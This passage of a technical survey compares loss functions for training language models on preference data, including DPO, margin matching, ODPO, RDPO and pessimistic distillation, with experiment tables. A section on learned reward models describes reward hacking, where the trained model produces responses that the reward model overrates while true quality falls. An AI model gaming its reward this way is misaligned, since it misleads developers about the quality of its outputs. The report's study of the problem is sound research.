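However, accurate win probabilities do not guarantee better writing. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that losses of this cross-entropy form fit the distribution of preferences much better than its own method but produce worse text. Its method uses the soft label to weight a geometric average of the responses' probabilities, and it also outperformed training on binary labels. The evidence for soft labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of using them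 in the loss.

### Earlier losses as special cases

Particular choices of distance and target give several earlier losses. For methods that use labels, the first response in the table is the recorded winner.

| Method | Distance | Target b | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite | exact in the limit |
| Conservative DPO | KL | logit(1 − ε) | exact, apart from an added constant |
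| IPO | squared | 1/2, with β = τ | exact, apart from a constant factor |
| Distilled DPO | squared | reward margin | exact, apart from a constant factor |
| MMPO | KL | γ · quality margin | exact, apart from a term that training cannot change |
| BRAIn | KL | reward margin/γ, with β = 1 | exact for two responses from the reference model |
| SimPO | KL | infinite | loose |

Sun and colleagues list all of these except MMPO, whose inclusion here follows from the algebra above. They also include direct Nash optimisation, which uses a response's average win rate as its reward.

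Fisch and colleagues recover IPO slightly differently, by giving the winner a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of 0. This makes their target 1 instead of 1/2, but the two descriptions agree because, under the squared distance, doubling both the target and β leaves the desired Δ unchanged.

*BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) comes from a different line of research, which trains a model to match a whole target distribution. The target is the best model under the penalised objective. For a group of responses sampled from the reference model, BRAIn computes target shares proportional to exp(r/γ) and model shares proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y), then minimises the KL divergence from the target shares to the model shares. With two responses, the target share of the first is σ(reward margin/γ), as in KL matching. If the better response has a target share of 1, the loss becomes DPO with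 β = 1.

Unlike the version in the table, the full BRAIn algorithm compares up to 32 responses at once and periodically switches to sampling from the newly trained model, with weights that correct for the change. In their experiments, Pandey and colleagues also averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, which the derivation does not include.

SimPO fits the family poorly. It has no reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length and subtracts a constant, also called γ, from the margin. Sun and colleagues match it only when γ = 0, using a reference model whose log-probability is proportional to length. They acknowledge that this reference model is not a valid probability distribution. The match is also inexact because such a reference model subtracts a multiple of the length, while SimPO divides by the length. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select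 Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes SimPO more closely, treating its implicit reward as DPO's reward with a uniform reference model, divided by the response's length.

### More than two responses

Sun and colleagues extend both distances to K responses per prompt. As with pairs, the term β log Z has to cancel.

The squared version takes each response's implicit reward and subtracts the average implicit reward of the other responses, which removes β log Z. It does the same subtraction for the scaled scores, then adds up the squared differences between the two sets of results. The KL version converts the implicit rewards and the scaled scores into probabilities that sum to one across the responses, as BRAIn does, which also removes β log Z.

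The squared and KL versions can move the same response's probability in opposite directions. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 4, 3 and 1, η is 1, and the trained model still equals its reference. The squared version gives slopes of −3 for A, −0.75 for B and 3.75 for C. It raises B's probability because B's score is above 2.5, the average of the other two. In the KL version, the model's share is 33% for each response, while the target shares are 70.5% for A, 25.9% for B and 3.5% for C. The slopes are −0.37, 0.07 and 0.30, so B's probability falls slightly.

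The squared version is directly linked to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm in that field, samples responses and changes the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. According to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025), RLOO gives an unbiased, low-variance estimate of how to increase the expected reward.

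Sun and colleagues show that in online training, where the model being trained generates the responses, a gradient step on the squared loss with η = 1 is an RLOO step, up to a constant factor. The reward in that step is the score minus β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the usual penalty for departing from the reference model. Online squared matching is therefore an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, derived in a new way. The equivalence does not hold offline, because the responses do not come from the current model.

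*REBEL* (2024) also uses a squared loss on reward differences, and samples at least one response in each pair from the current model. Its reference model is the model from the start of the current iteration, and its step size η corresponds to η/β in this report's notation.

This approach has some theoretical support. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of REBEL that samples both responses from the current model reaches near-optimal reward. The number of samples and training steps it needs depends on how readily the starting model produces optimal responses. The paper proves similar results for the squared-loss methods behind the Kimi language models. These methods subtract an estimated baseline from the reward instead of comparing pairs of responses. The proofs cover a simplified model that learns only linear weights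 on top of frozen features, and they rely on repeatedly resetting the reference model.

### A comparison with exact reward margins

An ordinary benchmark cannot easily show whether margins help, because a poor result may be due to the reward model rather than the loss. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for training and evaluation. They treated its scores as the truth, so the margins contained no error, which favours methods that use them.

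The experiment started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 example responses. Each fine-tuned model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 other prompts from real chatbot conversations. The reward model scored them, the highest-scoring one became the chosen response, and a random one became the rejected response. After training, the same reward model compared each new model's responses with those of its starting model. This comparison used 1,024 prompts from the same source as the training prompts and 805 from AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark.

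| Loss, 70-billion-parameter model | Responses | Win rate, same source (%) | Win rate, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2, offline | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 2, offline | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KL matching | 2, offline | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared matching | 2, offline | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| KL matching | 4, offline | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared matching | 4, offline | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| KL matching | 4, online | 85.7 | 85.5 |
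| Squared matching (RLOO) | 4, online | 78.5 | 76.1 |

In this test, offline training on margins did not beat training on labels. With the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 3 points higher than KL matching on prompts from the same source and 1.3 points higher on AlpacaEval, but each result comes from one run, so chance could explain gaps of this size. The 8-billion-parameter results, averaged over three runs, also show no clear difference between the two methods. DPO won 70.5% and KL matching 69.1% on prompts from the same source, with overlapping confidence intervals, and KL matching was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval. Squared matching was clearly worse, at 63.3% and 62.8%.

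The choice of pairs may explain part of this result. The best of several responses is often clearly better than a random one, so the data probably contained few near-ties, where a binary label is most misleading. The KL loss may also have behaved much like DPO. Sun and colleagues tuned η between 1 and 100, and at the upper end even modest margins produce targets close to certainty.

The length of training also matters. Sun and colleagues trained for one pass through 120,000 prompts, about 470 steps in batches of 256, and kept the best checkpoint, so DPO's infinite target had little time to harm the model. Kim and colleagues saw DPO deteriorate only in the third pass through their data.

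Pandey and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that soft labels helped. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, using 32 responses per prompt arranged in 16 pairs. Replacing each binary label with a soft label raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 87.4% to 89.2% when judged by the reward model used in training, and from 66.8% to 69.3% when judged by a separate language model. Their pairs did not always include the best response, so they probably contained more near-ties than those of Sun and colleagues.

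Comparing all 32 responses together added about 4 more points on both measures. Sun and colleagues saw no consistent gain from going from two responses to four.

Fisch and colleagues tested distilled DPO with a reward model that they trained on the same labels as DPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, distilled DPO and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties. They then introduced a misleading pattern by selecting 30,000 pairs of summaries in which the shorter one won more often than in the full dataset. Distilled DPO now beat both DPO and IPO, although its reward model had learned from the same skewed pairs. The reward model had no extra information about individual pairs, so the advantage came from how it generalised.

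Online training improved results with both matching losses in Sun and colleagues' experiment. With four responses per prompt, it raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on prompts from the same source from 77.1% to 85.7% with KL matching, but only from 76.1% to 78.5% with squared matching. These online runs covered at most 13% of the training prompts. KL matching was also more stable than RLOO, which crashed in several runs, and it raised the reward faster while keeping the model closer to its reference. At 8 billion parameters, KL matching led RLOO by only 0.7 points on prompts from the same source and by 3.1 on AlpacaEval.

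The experiment had no online version of DPO, so these online results do not show that margins are better than labels. They also depend on access to the true reward model. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with one learned from the preference pairs, the online win rate of the 70-billion-parameter model with KL matching fell to 52.9%.

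## Using the margin as an offset or alongside the label

Margin matching uses the scores in place of the label, so training stops updating on a pair once the implicit margin reaches the scaled reward margin. Other methods keep DPO's label and also subtract the reward margin inside the DPO loss, add a matching term to that loss, or use the reward margin to choose which pairs to train on.

### Subtracting an offset

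Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, propose ODPO, whose loss for a pair is

−log σ(βΔ − offset).

The offset is an increasing function of the difference between the two scores, multiplied by a constant α. When α = 0, the loss is the standard DPO loss. The scores can come from a reward model, a classifier or people. Llama 2's annotators, for instance, graded each preference from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure".

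ODPO's formula follows from another interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model, in which independent Gumbel noise is added to each response's implicit reward. The preferred response's noisy reward is higher than the other's with probability σ(βΔ), which DPO maximises. It is higher by more than the offset with probability σ(βΔ − offset), which ODPO maximises.

Answers A and C from the egg-boiling example have a reward margin of 3. Suppose ODPO uses 3 as the offset and margin matching uses 3 as the target. The table gives the slope of each loss with respect to the implicit margin. A negative slope means the update raises the implicit margin.

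| Implicit margin | DPO | ODPO, offset 3 | Squared matching | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.95 | −3 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.002 | −0.05 | 3 | 0.04 |

At an implicit margin of 3, the matching losses stop changing the margin, but ODPO still raises it as strongly as DPO does at the start of training. At 6, both matching losses lower the margin, while ODPO still raises it slightly. The offset shifts DPO's curve three units to the right, so the target margin for a single label is still infinite.

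When a pair of responses has many labels, ODPO's target is the offset plus logit(p), where p is the fraction of labels that prefer the first response. If the offset is a reward margin of 3 between A and C, and A beats C in 95% of labels, as that margin predicts, the target is about 6, because the same preference counts once through the labels and again through the scores.

A positive offset also doesn't help with near-ties. For A against B the offset is 1, so the first update has a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.50 under DPO. ODPO therefore pushes the model away from the correct answer B harder than DPO does, the problem that led NVIDIA to design RPO.

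In their main experiments, though, Amini and colleagues based the offset on the logarithm of the score difference, which is negative for differences below 1. With α = 1, a pair whose scores differ by g has a weight of g/(1 + g) in the first update. In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, scored from 0 to 2 by a sentiment classifier. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5, so the pair's initial weight was at most 0.33. Reviews with opposite sentiments differed by at least 1, which gave an initial weight of at least 0.50. The logarithm therefore made the offset mainly a way to give near-ties less weight.

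Amini and colleagues trained with many values of β and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence from the reference model. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO.

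The result for summarisation was weaker. The offsets came from human grades on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 Reddit posts at five sampling temperatures. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

The choice of offset function also mattered. In the film-review task, the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the raw score difference needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Much of ODPO's benefit may therefore come from using smaller margins for near-ties rather than larger margins for lopsided pairs.

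### Adding ratings to the reward

Viano and colleagues arrive at ODPO's loss with the raw difference by changing the objective. Suppose that labels reflect an unknown reward r(y) and that the dataset also contains a rating s(y) for each response. Write m for the winner's rating minus the loser's. Their first method, RDPO, maximises

average of [r(y) + (β/β₁) · s(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The setting β₁ controls how much the ratings count, and a smaller β₁ means more trust in them. The steps that gave DPO's best model now give

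π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β + s(y)/β₁) / Z.

Solving for r(y) and putting a pair's difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, as in DPO, gives

−log σ(βΔ − (β/β₁) · m).

This is ODPO with α = β/β₁. The double counting follows from the formula for π_opt, which makes the model optimal for the sum of two rewards, one inferred from labels and one read from ratings. If both measure the same thing and β = β₁ = 0.1, the sum is equivalent to a single reward with a penalty weight of 0.05.

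The product π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β₁), once rescaled, is the best model for the ratings alone. RDPO can therefore also be read as DPO with that model as the reference, although no one has to build it and training still starts from the original model.

RIPO replaces the log-sigmoid with IPO's squared error:

(βΔ − (β/β₁) · m − 1/2)².

RIPO's target is finite. When β₁ = β, the target is 1.5 for A against B and 3.5 for A against C, so RIPO matches the reward margin plus half a unit in favour of the recorded winner.

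The third method, ML-RDPO, treats the label and the rating difference as two measurements of one reward. It assumes that, for given responses, the two measurements are independent and that the rating difference is normally distributed around the true margin with variance V. The probability of seeing both is then a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

−log σ(βΔ) + (m − βΔ)²/(2V).

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distilled DPO loss, weighted by how precise the ratings are. Setting the slope to zero gives a target of

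βΔ = m + V · σ(−βΔ).

The label raises the target above the rating difference, but by less than V. With V = 1, the target is 1.23 for a difference of 1 and 3.05 for a difference of 3. ML-RDPO therefore avoids most of RDPO's double counting.

Since the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO can also train on pairs without ratings by leaving out the second term for them. RDPO would first need a model to predict the missing ratings. When Viano and colleagues kept ratings for only half of the pairs, ML-RDPO still beat DPO on a Mistral 7B model.

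### Why ratings can need less data

Preference labels carry little information about the size of large margins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lower-reward response wins about once in 400 comparisons at a margin of 6 and once in 22,000 at a margin of 10, so it takes hundreds of labels to distinguish the two margins. A single rating difference with noise of about one unit can usually distinguish them.

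Viano and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let R be the largest possible reward and N the number of pairs. The known guarantee for DPO limits its shortfall from the best model, measured by the penalised objective, to the order of

√(C · R² · e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / N),

where C measures how poorly the data cover the responses that candidate models would write, |Π| is the number of candidate models and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For ML-RDPO with a small V, R² + V takes the place of R² · e^(4R). The paper gives the exponent as R in some places and 4R in others. At R = 5 the factor is 148 in one case and nearly 500 million in the other, but both grow exponentially.

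RDPO's guarantee depends on the smaller of two errors, DPO's error term and the average squared error of the rating differences. The guarantee holds only if the developer sets β₁ from the ratio of these errors, and that ratio is normally unknown.

The proofs need several conditions:

- Both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution.
- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and rewards have known limits.
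- The candidate models include the best model for every reward within those limits.
- Training finds the exact minimum among models whose implicit margins, after subtracting any offset, stay between −R and R.

ML-RDPO also needs rating errors that are normally distributed and average to zero. The theorems compare upper bounds on error, so they do not prove that DPO needs exponentially more data. An earlier conjecture is that no offline method that uses only labels can avoid the exponential factor.

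### Tests of the rating-based methods

Viano and colleagues trained three fine-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback with its GPT-4 ratings. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from a public chatbot comparison site.

RDPO won all three Arena-Hard comparisons. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO came first with Zephyr and Mistral, and NVIDIA's RPO came first with Llama. DPO, IPO, SimPO and distilled DPO, which each use only labels or only ratings, won none of the six comparisons. RIPO performed worse than RDPO.

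The tuning favoured the new methods. Viano and colleagues tried five values each of β₁ and V on Zephyr and carried the best ones over to the other models, while DPO kept a standard β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The Zephyr trials suggest that these settings suited DPO badly:

| Setting on Zephyr 7B | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.1 |
| RDPO, β₁ = 1 | 11.7 |
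| RDPO, β₁ = 0.1 | 23.4 |
| RDPO, β₁ = 0.01 | 16.0 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 1 | 2.4 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 0.1 | 17.7 |
| ML-RDPO, V = 0.01 | 23.5 |

At β₁ = 1, the offset is only a tenth of the rating difference, so RDPO is close to DPO. Training with this setting made the model worse. A better-tuned DPO might have narrowed the gap.

ML-RDPO's lead over distilled DPO is weak evidence that the label added anything. At ML-RDPO's best setting, V = 0.01, the rating term contributes a slope of 100 for each unit of mismatch, while the label term contributes at most 1. This makes the loss almost the same as distilled DPO's. Viano and colleagues also ran distilled DPO at a tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, which could explain the lead.

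The best settings also changed with model size. With SmolLM2, a family of small open models, RPO and RIPO did best at 135 million parameters and RDPO did best at 1.7 billion. RDPO's best β₁ at 1.7 billion was 0.005, a twentieth of its value for the larger models. If β is 0.1, a rating difference of 1 gives an offset of 20. Every pair with a visible rating difference then starts with a weight near 1, so the size of that difference hardly affects the early updates.

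### Margins set without a reward model

SimPO subtracts the same constant, γ, from every pair's margin, which is β times the difference in average log-probability per token. The update's weight falls to one half when the margin equals γ, which corresponds to a per-token difference of γ/β. The margin can still grow beyond γ.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *ξ-DPO* how sensitive SimPO is to this constant. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two kinds of data, one where the model's initial margins were small and one where they were large. On the small-margin data, with β = 2, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 3.2% at γ = 6. On the large-margin data, with β = 10, the win rate stayed between 30% and 32%.

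Fan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data, but the runs also used different values of β. At γ = 6, the target difference in per-token log-probability, γ/β, was 3 for the small-margin runs and only 0.6 for the large-margin runs. A difference of 3 makes each of the winner's tokens about 20 times as probable as the loser's on average. The collapse may simply be due to an extreme γ/β.

Their own method replaces both settings with one. It divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which keeps the margin between −1 and 1, and penalises the squared distance between this margin and a shared target ξ. The target is a high percentile of the model's margins before training, the 95th for data labelled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one. On AlpacaEval, the method's length-adjusted win rate was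 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's across four experimental setups.

Pairs that have already passed the target have almost no effect on training under this loss. When Fan and colleagues changed the loss to pull those pairs back, the adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 8B model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training. The result does not apply directly to margin matching, which also pulls pairs back but towards targets that vary with the reward, though it shows that a badly placed finite target can greatly reduce performance.

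*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate offset for each pair during training. The offset rises along an S-shaped curve with the margin that the model currently assigns to the pair, and a penalty keeps the offsets from becoming too unequal. A pair that the model ranks contrary to its label therefore gets a smaller offset, which helps if the label is wrong but weakens the correction to the model if the label is right. Adding this method to SimPO raised the average of three benchmark scores by 2.1 to 3.0 points for Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models, and by 5.8 points for Qwen 2.5 7B.

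*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts β instead of using an offset. After each batch, it lowers β if the average implicit margin, βΔ, is above a target (0.4 in the main tests) and raises it if the margin is below the target. With an average Δ of 40, β therefore settles near 0.01, and it halves if Δ doubles. This keeps the updates strong but doesn't limit Δ, so the model can keep moving away from its reference.

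The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 19.2% with DPO to 22.7% for Llama 3 8B, and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3 8B. Schedules that changed β at fixed times reached at most 20.3% in the Llama test. DPO and SimPO can therefore gain several points from better control of the margin, without any information about how much better each preferred response is. Better control of the margin may also explain part of any gain from a reward-based offset over plain DPO.

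### Choosing pairs by their margin

A developer can also use the reward margin before training, to decide which pairs to keep. Earlier studies recommended pairs with large reward margins, or pairs with small implicit margins because the model has not yet learned to separate them. The two rules often disagree about the same pair. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) combines them in a score called alignment potential:

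|reward margin| − |implicit margin|.

If the implicit margin is 0.5 for both egg-boiling pairs, A against C scores 2.5 and A against B scores 0.5, so the method would choose A against C first.

Using absolute values protects against some of the reward model's mistakes. In one example from the study, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the language model's margin was 5.5 in favour of the right one. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the faulty pair would look very valuable. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The same rule also discards pairs where the language model is confidently wrong and most needs correcting.

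The study trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with SimPO on the top 40% of about 60,000 pairs, ranked by each rule, and compared the results with training on a random 40%. Both single-margin rules beat random selection, and alignment potential beat both of them. It outscored random selection by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. These results favour selecting pairs with larger reward margins and smaller implicit ones.

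Another test added 10,000 pairs to a starting set of 10,000. The new pairs came either from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts or from prompts the model had rewritten, filtered by one of the two scores. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3 8B.

| Added pairs | Trained with DPO (%) | Trained with SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary prompts | 42.7 | 35.8 |
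| Rewritten prompts, largest reward margins | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Rewritten prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.8 | 43.8 |

Under SimPO, selecting by either score clearly helped. Under DPO, ordinary prompts did as well as the best selection and better than selection by reward margin alone. Kim and colleagues' filter for near-ties gave similarly mixed results. How useful a large margin is depends on the training loss and on what else the dataset contains.

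The study proves that training on the pairs furthest from their targets needs less than half as many steps as training on random pairs, assuming that every response has its own parameter and rewards are exact. With real scores, the largest gaps also include the reward model's worst errors, so the practical method departs from the theorem and uses absolute values.

### What each method assumes about the reward scale

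Doubling every score changes no label, but it changes what several of these methods learn.

| Use of the margin | Effect of doubling every score | Setting that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| RDPO, or ODPO with the raw difference | every offset doubles | double β₁, or halve α |
| ODPO with the logarithm | every offset rises by 0.69α | none |
| RIPO | the rating part of the target doubles | double β₁ |
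| ML-RDPO | the target roughly doubles | none, short of rescaling the ratings |
| SimPO and the margins set without a reward model | none | not needed |
| Selection by reward margin | none | not needed |
| Selection by alignment potential | reward margins count for more | double the β in the implicit margin |

ML-RDPO requires the strongest assumption about the ratings. Its label term measures βΔ in Bradley-Terry units, so the ratings must use those units too, and UltraFeedback's collection process does not ensure this. RDPO only needs ratings proportional to the true reward, because β₁ can rescale them.

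Selecting the pairs with the largest reward margins depends only on the order of the margins, so rescaling that preserves this order doesn't change the selection. However, the method still compares margins across prompts. If a reward model spreads its scores widely on coding questions and narrowly on medical ones, the selected data will contain too much code, even if the model ranks the two responses in every pair correctly.

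## Errors in the reward margin and protection against them

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still get the margins between them wrong. In the egg-boiling example, scores of 4, 3 and 1 for A, B and C give the same ranking as scores of 4, 1.5 and 1, but the second set rates the correct answer B almost as low as the wrong answer C. DPO trains identically on both sets because it uses only the ranking, while margin matching has different targets for each set. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, an error of 1 in the margin moves the target log-ratio gap Δ by 10, which changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000.

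One setting can correct a reward scale that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but not a scale that varies between prompts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this case with a Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise scale q:

P(A beats B) = σ((r(A) − r(B))/q).

A margin of 3 with q = 3 gives the same 73% as a margin of 1 with q = 1. Binary labels provide information only about the ratio of the margin to q, so even an unlimited number of them is not enough to distinguish a large margin on a noisy prompt from a small margin on a clear one.

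Human grades can be similarly unreliable, because annotators who agree on which response is better may still interpret the grading scale differently (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*). For example, one annotator may grade two responses 5 and 4, while another grades them 4 and 2.

The reward model makes its most serious errors on responses unlike those it learned from. As the language model changes during training, it starts to write text that no annotator has compared, and the reward model may then misjudge which of two responses is better, as well as by how much.

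### A reward model learned from the preference data

In the main experiment by Sun and colleagues, the same judge provided the training scores and evaluated the models. They then repeated the online runs with scores from a reward model trained only on the preference pairs, but kept the original judge for evaluation. The table gives win rates against the starting model on prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

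| Online training, 4 responses per prompt | Judge's scores (%) | Learned scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, KL matching | 85.7 | 52.9 |
| 70 billion parameters, squared matching | 78.5 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, KL matching | 78.6 | 57.3 |
| 8 billion parameters, squared matching | 77.9 | 57.3 |

A model identical to its starting point would score 50%, so using the learned reward model removed nearly all of the larger model's gain. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's scores fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Sun and colleagues also used the judge to choose checkpoints, which a developer with only the learned scores could not do, so the result could be worse in practice.

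Offline DPO did much better with the same labels, winning 81.7% of comparisons at 70 billion parameters and 70.5% at 8 billion, so the labels contained enough information for a large improvement. DPO applied the labels only to responses that the judge had compared, whereas the online runs relied on the learned reward model to score new ones. Offline KL matching is not a fair comparison here because it also used the judge's scores.

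The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from wrong margins and how much from wrong rankings. An online run using only the learned model's rankings would have helped separate the two. The training pairs may also have prepared the reward model poorly, since each compared the best of several responses with a random one, while online training often requires comparing two good responses. Sun and colleagues did not look for the best way to train a reward model. They recommend offline training with newly labelled responses in each round when people supply the labels.

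### Optimising for a family of reward models

If a developer cannot tell which reward model is right, one cautious approach is to train for the least favourable of several plausible ones. Fisch and colleagues call this pessimistic distillation. For a family of reward models, they look for the language model π that maximises the smallest value, over all r in the family, of

(average of r under π − average of r under π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

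Subtracting the reference model's average reward removes constant differences between reward models, so a reward model that gives every response a low score does not automatically count as the worst case.

The problem has a simpler form. For a single reward model r, let π_r be the best model under the usual penalised objective. Substituting its formula into the expression above gives exactly

β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

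This KL divergence puts the reference model first, the opposite order from the usual penalty. The least favourable reward model allows the smallest improvement, so its best model, which is the cautious solution, is the nearest to the reference model by this measure.

Suppose the reference model writes A and C equally often, β is 1, and the family contains every margin between 1 and 3 in A's favour. The best model for a margin of 3 writes A 95% of the time. If the true margin is 1, that model's penalised improvement is −0.05, slightly worse than no training. The best model for a margin of 1 writes A 73% of the time and improves on the reference model for every margin in the family. Pessimistic distillation therefore chooses the margin of 1.

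The equivalence requires the family to include averages of its members. For example, if one reward model scores A 3 higher than C and another scores C 3 higher than A, the cautious choice is the reference model. This corresponds to a margin of zero, the average of the two, which neither reward model gives. A small family may contain no good approximation to people's preferences, while a very large one can penalise every change and prevent the model from learning.

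In practice, Fisch and colleagues minimise

squared matching loss for the closest reward model + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

For each batch, the "closest" reward model is the one in the family whose margins best match the trained model's implicit margins. The KL term grows without limit if the trained model stops producing something that the reference model produces, which guards against DPO driving down the probability of good responses. Even with a single reward model, the KL term has the effect of pessimism over all reward models with similar margins. Adding the term to the DPO loss gives pessimistic DPO.

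The main test was the experiment with skewed summary pairs in which distilled DPO beat DPO and IPO. A reward model trained on human preferences served as an oracle that relabelled every pair and later evaluated the results. Longer summaries won 61% of all relabelled comparisons, but their win rate ranged from 20% to 80% across the training sets. For the family of reward models, Fisch and colleagues trained five models on subsets in which this rate also ranged from 20% to 80%.

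Distillation from the family of reward models generally did best when the longer summary won at most half the time, but a single reward model did best when that rate was above 60%. Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the distillation methods, so most of the benefit came from using an explicit reward model rather than from the KL term.

When the training pairs favoured short summaries, the closest reward model was often one trained on pairs favouring long ones. The family of reward models could therefore correct a bias in the training data, but only because its designers had deliberately varied length. A family made from successive checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the length-varied family won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. The method is likely to help less than it did in the summary experiment when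 developers do not know which bias to look for.

### Random errors in ratings

Keeping the preference label limits the harm that a wrong rating can do. For example, RDPO, a method from Viano and colleagues, keeps the label and subtracts a scaled rating difference inside the DPO loss. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B after swapping the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10% or 30% of the pairs. Performance fell quickly as the number of swaps grew when β₁ was 1/40, a setting that relies heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed when β₁ was 1/10. Adding Gaussian noise to the ratings gave a similar result.

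At β = 0.1, setting β₁ to 1/40 relies more on the ratings and multiplies each rating difference by 4, while setting it to 1/10 leaves the difference unchanged. Suppose the chosen response should be rated 1 higher than the rejected one, but the two ratings are swapped, so it is rated 1 lower. The pair's first update then has a weight of 0.27 at β₁ = 1/10 and 0.02 at β₁ = 1/40, compared with 0.50 under DPO. The swap weakens the update, but the preference label still determines its direction. Margin matching has no separate label, so it would train the model towards the worse response.

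RDPO's theoretical guarantee depends on the smaller of the rating error and DPO's own error, because the developer can trust the ratings less by raising β₁. As β₁ grows, RDPO turns into DPO, so some setting always makes bad ratings harmless, though the developer still has to find it. Random swaps and noise are easier to withstand than a consistent bias towards, say, long answers, because random errors partly cancel across many pairs.

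### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues use human grades of preference strength as margins and estimate the noise scale q from the prompt. Write t for the scaled margin of a pair. They compare two losses:

−log σ(βΔ/q − t) and −log σ((βΔ − t)/q).

With t = 3 and q = 2, the first loss raises the required implicit margin from 3 to 6. This makes sense if annotators grade strength relative to the noise on that prompt. The second loss keeps the required margin at 3 but is less sensitive to departures from it, which suits grades that measure reward directly.

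Estimating q is difficult. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, even if the quantities inside σ in the second loss were known exactly, the margins for a prompt could determine q only if no set of scores, one per response, would give all those margins as differences. Grades of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C meet this condition, because scores that gave the first two margins would give 2 for A over C. Margins from a reward model never meet it, since each is by definition a difference between two scores. A single pair never meets it either, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair.

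The method therefore pools information across prompts. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot models, each on four of the groups. Each pilot computes implicit margins for the group it was not trained on. A small network then learns to predict q, limited to between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt, and stays fixed while the final model trains. A prompt tends to get a larger q when the pilot's implicit margin is smaller than the graded one. This may be because the prompt is ambiguous, the task is hard or the pilot model is poor, so q is not a clean measure of annotators' uncertainty.

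The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences graded by strength. The Skywork reward model judged the comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts. All the methods with graded margins use the second loss.

| Method | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|
| Graded margins | 54.8 |
| Graded margins and prompt scale | 55.8 |
| Graded margins, divided by length | 56.6 |
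| Graded margins and prompt scale, divided by length | 65.3 |
| SimPO | 58.9 |
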